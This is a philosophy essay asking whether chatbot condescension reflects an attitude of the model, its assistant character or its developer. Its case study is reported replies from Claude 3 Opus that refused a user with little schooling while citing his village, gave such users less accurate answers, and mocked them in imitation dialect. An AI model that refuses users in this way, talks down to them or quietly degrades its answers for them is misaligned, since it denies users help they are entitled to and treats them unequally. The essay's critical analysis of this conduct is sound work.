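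The English examples are 10,469 excerpts from news articles about vulnerable groups. One reports a businessman's suggestion that families with money to spare should "adopt poor families" and help them out of poverty. The dataset's creators divided such language into seven types:

- presenting oneself as the saviour of people in need;
- offering a shallow solution to a serious hardship;
- making assumptions about a group;
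- giving advice as an authority on other people's lives;
- softening hardship with poetic metaphors;
- expressing pity in flowery language;
- praising poverty as beautiful.

Well-meaning people write in all of these ways, which supports the view that condescension doesn't require hostility. The village refusal contains the clear assumption that life in a small village leaves a person unprepared for technical terms. But the excerpts describe poor people to newspaper readers, whereas a chatbot talks to the person concerned, so a classifier trained on the excerpts might miss much of what would offend Alexei. Patronising language is also hard to detect. When Xiang and colleagues tested their best classifier on excerpts it hadn't been trained on, it found about half of the patronising ones, and only 57% of those it flagged were patronising. They note that human judges also find the task difficult,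 which is a reason for caution about any exact count of a chatbot's condescending replies.

### The objection from the badly worded sign

Suppose a museum sign reads "Simple visitors use the side door" because a translator confused "simple" with "single". On the treatment reading, the sign seems condescending, although nobody looks down on anyone and the visitors probably find it funny. The objection is that a definition that includes this sign doesn't capture what people mind about condescension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can say a virus doesn't respect national borders without attributing agency to it. Perhaps a chatbot is condescending only in a similarly loose sense.

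Cornell's point about justifications answers part of the objection. Once visitors realise that the sign is a mistranslation, they have an innocent explanation for its wording, and it no longer conveys that they are stupid. But no innocent explanation comes to mind for a sign telling patients not to trouble the doctor with questions about their own results, and a patient could fairly call it condescending without first asking whoever wrote it what they meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also accepts that rules, laws and institutions can express disrespect, although they have no feelings about anyone.

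Another difference is that the museum's sign has the same words for everyone, so no visitor can complain of being singled out. Claude's refusal was a reply to one person and cited his background, so whatever produced it was responding to something about him. That is much closer to how people condescend to each other.

This reply to the objection succeeds, but it changes the argument. If an act can be condescending because of what it conveys, the model doesn't need to believe anything about Alexei, or even to have a user model. Step 6 could then be true of the refusal even if several earlier steps were false. But step 7 is about a condescending attitude, which a condescending act doesn't establish. Anyone who uses the treatment reading to defend step 6 will need other evidence that the system has such an attitude.

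### Three kinds of answer to Alexei

The refusal that mentioned Alexei's village is condescending on the treatment reading. Its reasons for withholding the answer make sense only if we assume he couldn't understand or weigh it. Uncertainty about the science would have been an innocent reason, but it would not have required mentioning his village.

The refusal can't be defended as role-play in the way the actor's sneer can, because Alexei, unlike the actor's colleague, hadn't agreed to be in a play. He is in the waiter's position. On the attitude reading, whether the refusal is condescending remains open, because a model could have produced these words by ranking itself above Alexei, by continuing a pattern of cautious refusals, or by imitating people who talk to villagers in this way.

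The definition is harder to apply to a silent drop in accuracy. If a chatbot tells Alexei that Greek statues were white, the answer conveys nothing about him. Neither he nor anyone else who read only his conversation could tell that the chatbot would have told a professor the statues were painted. Similarly, a restaurant that politely serves yesterday's fish to tourists cheats them. If the owner does it because he thinks tourists don't matter, his attitude is condescending, but the way the waiter serves them is not.

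Someone who compared many conversations would see that people like Alexei get worse answers, but what this conveyed would depend on the available explanations. One is that the model imitates web pages on which naive questions get poor replies, which involves no ranking of people. The pattern would convey something different if the developer knew about it and left it alone because few of those affected would notice. Without evidence that the developer did this, it is more accurate to call the unannounced drop in quality unfair than condescending.

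A simplified explanation may or may not be condescending. Suppose Alexei asks how a vaccine works and gets a short answer in everyday words, with an offer of more detail. This implies at most that he may not know the technical terms, which is true of most people who ask, and it lets him decide whether to hear more. The same answer would be condescending if it began with a promise to keep things very simple for someone from a village, even if the explanation itself suited him.

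Repetition also matters. Cornell thinks a claim to know better is tolerable when it is limited, as when a friend points out that you have a weakness for cakes, but objectionable when it extends to your judgment in general. He compares two people who want a friend to stop smoking. One, a smoker himself, secretly removes the cigarettes from their fishing trip. The other tapes pictures of his friend's children to the packets and makes his friend ask permission to smoke. Cornell finds the second more objectionable, although he uses less force, because his constant interference expresses a general lack of respect.

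A chatbot with a memory could behave like the second friend. One simple answer about vaccines would be harmless. But if the chatbot had once stored a note that Alexei had little schooling, and then simplified every answer for years, including those about engines, the answers together would convey a low view of him that no single answer did. Alberts and colleagues make a similar point about small slights that build up over a long relationship, especially when the user has already corrected the system. If Alexei asked for the full explanation and the chatbot went back to the simple version the next day, its simplifying could no longer be justified as adjusting to what he knew.

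## Whether the attitude would belong to the model, its character or its makers

Suppose Claude's refusal to answer Alexei came from a condescending attitude and not just a habit of cautious wording. Step 7 of the argument is that this attitude belongs to the system itself. But "the system" could mean several things, and many people also helped produce the reply.

| Candidate | Best argument that the attitude is its own | What would count against it |
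|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Its weights produce the same treatment in one conversation after another | Small changes to the prompt reverse the treatment |
| The network as it runs on one conversation | Nothing else registers Alexei in particular | Its estimate of him doesn't last from one reply to the next |
| The assistant character | The refusal is in its voice and suits its caution | The model treats Alexei the same way when it plays other characters |
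| The authors of the training text | They wrote the stereotypes that the network learned | They never addressed Alexei, and many wrote respectfully about villagers |
| The raters | They rewarded replies that sounded careful | The treatment appears before post-training |
| The company | It chose the training and could change it | It did not know, and acted promptly once it did |

### Role-play all the way down

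Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the network has no attitudes. They describe a chatbot built from a network that has had only pre-training. Its developers precede the user's first message with a short script that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue for the network to continue. We can then talk about the character's beliefs, as we talk about Hamlet's, without attributing them to the network. On this view the network has no beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and no true self behind the parts it plays.

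A network does not choose a character before it starts replying, as an actor usually does before going on stage. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to someone who plays twenty questions without choosing an object. The chatbot answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, a chatbot that has just refused Alexei might not have settled on a worried friend or a tactful snob. Either character could have written the refusal, and only later replies would rule one out.

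Researchers can also test a stated reason by generating the reply repeatedly. Shanahan and colleagues expect a chatbot that is making something up to give very different answers each time, and one with wrong information in its weights to repeat the same mistake. If researchers generated the village refusal a hundred times and it nearly always cited Alexei's schooling, they would have some reason to think that it came from a stable estimate. If the reason varied, for example between danger and the model's own ignorance, it would look improvised.

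Shanahan and colleagues focus mainly on networks before post-training, and they accept that further training may blur the distinction between a network and its characters. Claude 3 Opus had such training. If a network plays one character nearly all the time, it is less clear what we add by saying it is only playing. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) discuss David Chalmers's suggestion that a network "realises" a character it never drops, so that the character's beliefs are the network's own. They leave open how often the network could drop the character before this stopped being true.

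### What in a chatbot could have a view of Alexei

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), sets aside the dispute about real beliefs by speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if it meets the interpretationist's standard for belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. He then asks what has the quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his criteria. The entity must

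- actually process the messages and produce the replies;
- last through the conversation;
- have coherent apparent beliefs and desires;
- have the beliefs and desires that it appears to have;
- be a single, unified system.

Chalmers rejects the trained network because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may move between computers in different states, and each computer handles many conversations at once. A better candidate is the network as it runs on one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. But a service may switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the "thread", the series of instances that handle the same conversation in turn.

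In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar conclusion from the interpretationist account of belief. They argue that no fairly simple set of beliefs and desires predicts what a network does for all its users, but that one can predict what it does in a single conversation. They expect a chatbot to try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals that the prompt adds. Adding a low view of Alexei to this description would be justified only if it improved the predictions. The desire to be harmless already predicts the refusal to discuss bombs, but it doesn't predict the remark about his life in a small village.

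Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a chatbot lasts long enough to have a view of anyone. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect the computation of one word to the next, so the persisting speaker is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses information it computed at earlier positions in the text. With 100 earlier positions to draw on, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 channels for this information, each carrying 128 numbers.

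Some of this information works like a plan. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word, and the line ended with "rabbit". An estimate of Alexei that formed while the network read his biography could likewise influence every word of the refusal. If the service then switched models, the new model would have to form its own estimate from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin would therefore count two minds, while Chalmers counts one thread.

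They also think that a mind might be tied to a character. They describe research in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 kinds of character. In all three, the main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the usual assistant, with teachers and librarians at the assistant end and ghosts and demons at the other. One model drifted away from the assistant end during a conversation and began to describe itself as conscious. It stopped doing so when the researchers held its activations near that end.

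Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways to count minds by character. A mind could be the part of one conversation in which a single character is active, or all the machinery in a network that produces that character in any conversation. The choice affects whether Alexei can complain that he was treated worse than other users. On the first view, the mind that refused him dealt with no other user, so it didn't treat him worse than anyone else. On the second view, if the same assistant character answers everybody, one mind refused Alexei and helped Dr Williams, the Harvard neuroscientist.

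An estimate of a user and an attitude to him might belong to different things. Beckmann and Butlin tested Qwen3-32B on a conversation that drew it away from its assistant character, and kept its activations close to those of the assistant character only while it was writing. This kept the replies in character but barely changed the activations while the model read the user's messages. They suggest that the network represents the user independently of the character it is playing. The evidence is thin because they used one conversation and a measure unrelated to competence.

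Preferences, by contrast, seem to depend on the character. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the activations that reflects how much a model likes a task. For writing a phishing email, this direction was only weakly active when the model played the assistant, but strongly active when it played an evil character. Contempt is more like a preference than an estimate of someone's schooling, so it might be present with some characters and absent with others, while the network's estimate of Alexei stayed the same.

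### The replies in dialect

Claude's replies in imitation dialect are the hardest to attribute to the model, its character or its makers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues print seven replies, chosen at random from those they found condescending, mocking or patronising, and describe them as replies to foreign users with little schooling. One gives the correct answer about ancient statues, but begins "I tink" and says the statues were painted when "dey was first made".

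This is easy to read as mockery. Alexei leaves out words but spells the rest correctly, so a model that continued in his style would not write "tink" or "dey". Such spellings are common in comic writing about foreigners and country people. A person who answered a Russian in this voice would be making fun of him, even if the answer was right.

Yet in several replies, the speaker doesn't look down on anyone. The village refusal mentions "your small village", but the speaker says "In my village" in the reply about inflation and "our village" in one about the water cycle. Asked about amniotic eggs, Claude wrote that these were "mighty big scientific words" and that biology wasn't a priority for "us country folk". This speaker ranks himself below the person asking. He also mentions whittling wood, a hobby of Jimmy, the Texan, so the paper may have listed this reply under the wrong kind of user.

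If the replies mock villagers, the mockery belongs to whoever writes the villager's lines. Anthropic points out that to continue the story about Linda and David, a model has to represent the story's implied author as well as its characters. The writer of a comic sketch can despise a peasant who is humble in the sketch. Two of the seven replies open with a stage direction, which is the author's wording rather than the character's; one reads "speaks in simple, broken English". Berger and Dung describe other researchers who treat stage directions and slang as signs that a model is writing fiction.

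The prompt may have encouraged this by placing a first-person biography directly before the question without explaining whether the biography described the user or was a voice to imitate. But the model did not always confuse the two. The reply about bar graphs addresses Alexei by name, though still in broken English. Claude also refused some of this group's questions in fluent, standard English. It apparently switched between a careful assistant and a comic villager from one question to the next, so the villager is unlikely to be a character that the network realises.

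### How to tell a part from an opinion

Berger and Dung point out that a network that plays a character well will behave much as if it had that character's attitudes. They suggest varying the incentives separately from the cues about which character to play. If Alexei said he would lose his job without a correct answer, a model that was trying to protect him should weigh that against the risk of misleading him. A model that had started playing a comic character should respond more to cues about the kind of text it is writing.

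Researchers could also vary the prompt. One version would state that the user wrote the biography and wants answers in standard English, and another would ask the model to play Alexei. A third would keep the user's biography but have the model answer as a gruff mechanic or a kindly schoolteacher. They would record the tone of the reply each time and measure the model's estimate of the user with a separate task, such as choosing which of two explanations to send the user.

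| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The dialect stops once the prompt makes clear who the user is, and he is treated like anyone else | The model had slipped into a part |
| The dialect stops, but he still gets more refusals and simpler explanations than others | A low estimate lay behind the part |
| The estimate stays low whichever character answers | It belongs to the network or to the running conversation |
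| The estimate is low only when the usual assistant answers | It belongs to the assistant character |

To tell whether the attitude belongs to the network or to a single conversation, the researchers could repeat the test in many new conversations, much as Smolin and Wilder compared beliefs across branches of one conversation. If the estimate were low in nearly all the new conversations, the attitude would be more likely to belong to the network.

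Research on role-play gives conflicting hints about the likely result. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a probe to measure whether models playing figures such as Darwin and Thucydides represented statements as true. Prompting a model to play a part changed its answers but hardly changed the probe's readings. The readings changed much more after a kind of narrow training that makes models broadly malicious. But Lampinen and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found that a direction for truth did change with the character. If estimates of users are as stable under prompting as the probe's readings were, a low estimate of Alexei would survive the end of the dialect. But each character could have its own estimate if these estimates change with the character, as Lampinen and colleagues found for truth.

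Another test would be to challenge what the chatbot says. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their models' statements and found that models were more likely to defend those that the network represented as true, though the correlation was only 0.21. Alexei could ask the chatbot why it was talking to him like that. If it was playing a comic part, it would probably stop at once. A model with a low estimate of him might drop the accent but still advise him to leave the subject to experts.

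### Whether the attitude could be the company's

The jokes plausibly came from people who wrote the training text. Somebody invented peasants who say "tink" and "dey", and may well have despised them. But contempt for peasants in general, perhaps a century ago, is not an attitude towards Alexei. The training text presumably also includes many respectful exchanges with people who write imperfect English, so something else must explain why he was mocked. Raters may have favoured cautious refusals, but they are unlikely to have favoured a reply about what "da monkey" will learn. Post-training more likely failed to remove the dialect than created it.

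The company decides what to train on, what to reward and when to release a model. Its staff can have attitudes, but it is less obvious that the company can. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that groups can have attitudes that do not simply match those of their members. Suppose three managers must decide whether a chatbot should withhold medical answers from users with little schooling. They agree that it should only if such users often misread the answers and a misreading is worse than no answer.

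| | Do they often misread answers? | Is misreading worse than no answer? | Should the chatbot withhold answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company settles each of the first two questions by majority vote and follows the result, it will withhold the answers, even though two of its three managers oppose doing so. If it then writes training instructions and answers complaints on the same basis, we can sensibly say that the company thinks these users can't be trusted with medical answers. An interpretationist would agree, because this view predicts the company's conduct better than its managers' opinions do. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made such a decision about people like Alexei.

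Companies also write down how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic bases Claude's training on a constitution that describes a character and its values, as Beckmann and Butlin note, and OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. If such a document tells the chatbot not to talk down to people or underrate what they can handle, and the chatbot still condescends to some users, it is going against the company's instructions. That is a reason not to attribute the attitude to the company, just as we wouldn't call a bank rude because one cashier broke its rule against rudeness.

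But a written rule is only part of the evidence about what a company wants. The bank would have a weaker defence if it never checked how its cashiers spoke to customers, and none if it heard complaints from immigrants every week and acted only on those from wealthy clients. A company may also tell its chatbot to respect users and never to mislead them, and these instructions conflict when an uneducated user asks a difficult question. If the company trains hard for caution and hardly tests for respect, those choices are better evidence of its priorities than the document is. In any case, Anthropic's current constitution dates from 2026, so it can't show what the company wanted from Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

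A rule that describes the assistant may also have little effect on the dialect, because it can make the assistant more respectful without stopping the model from slipping into another character. A company would have to prevent that slip, for instance by training the model on first-person biographies in imperfect English.

The remaining charge against the company would be negligence, but negligence can be disrespectful. A company that tests its chatbot with questions from doctors and engineers, but never from people like Alexei, may have no opinion of him, but it would still be giving his interests less weight than theirs. To find out whether this was an accident, we could compare how quickly the company fixes equally serious faults that affect different groups of users. If it were consistently slower to fix faults affecting poor or foreign users, its rule against condescension would be a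 weak defence.

### Chatbots that apologise

Apologies raise a similar problem, because a chatbot can produce the words of an apology without the attitude that apologies normally express. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" and that his trust was important to it, though it didn't yet know what the question had been. In another case, Google's Gemini made the surgeon in a story male, and when the user asked why, it apologised for "a subconscious bias on my part".

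Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots' apologies are not real apologies. Apologising requires first-person attitudes, which a system doesn't acquire by repeating sentences with "I" in them. It also requires a speaker who can recognise a wrong and commit to doing better, whereas a chatbot may apologise whenever someone complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs, but think their argument holds even if chatbots do. The point about commitment is the most convincing, since a chatbot with no memory of a conversation cannot carry a commitment into the next one, though it is less convincing for chatbots with a memory.

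If this argument is right, a patronising sentence is not enough to show that a chatbot ranks itself above the user, just as "I'm really sorry" is not enough to show remorse. If Alexei complained and Claude admitted that it had looked down on him, the admission would be no better evidence than Gemini's talk of a subconscious bias, because the complaint could have prompted it.

Claude's condescending replies differ from chatbot apologies in two important ways. Chatbots apologise to almost anyone who complains, but the condescending replies went mostly to users with little schooling, so they depended on something about the person. Also, an apology without remorse doesn't serve its purpose, whereas a reply can belittle someone without an attitude behind it, at least if condescension is a way of treating people.

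Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of what the weightiest apologies contain. The person apologising must be the one responsible for the wrong and must promise not to repeat it. The conversation in which Claude refused Alexei is over, and the assistant character has no control over its own training. The authors and raters could regret what they contributed, but they can't change the model either. Anthropic can retrain its models, test them on people who write like Alexei, and publish the results. So it could owe him an apology, and be able to make one, even if nobody who works there has ever looked down on a villager.
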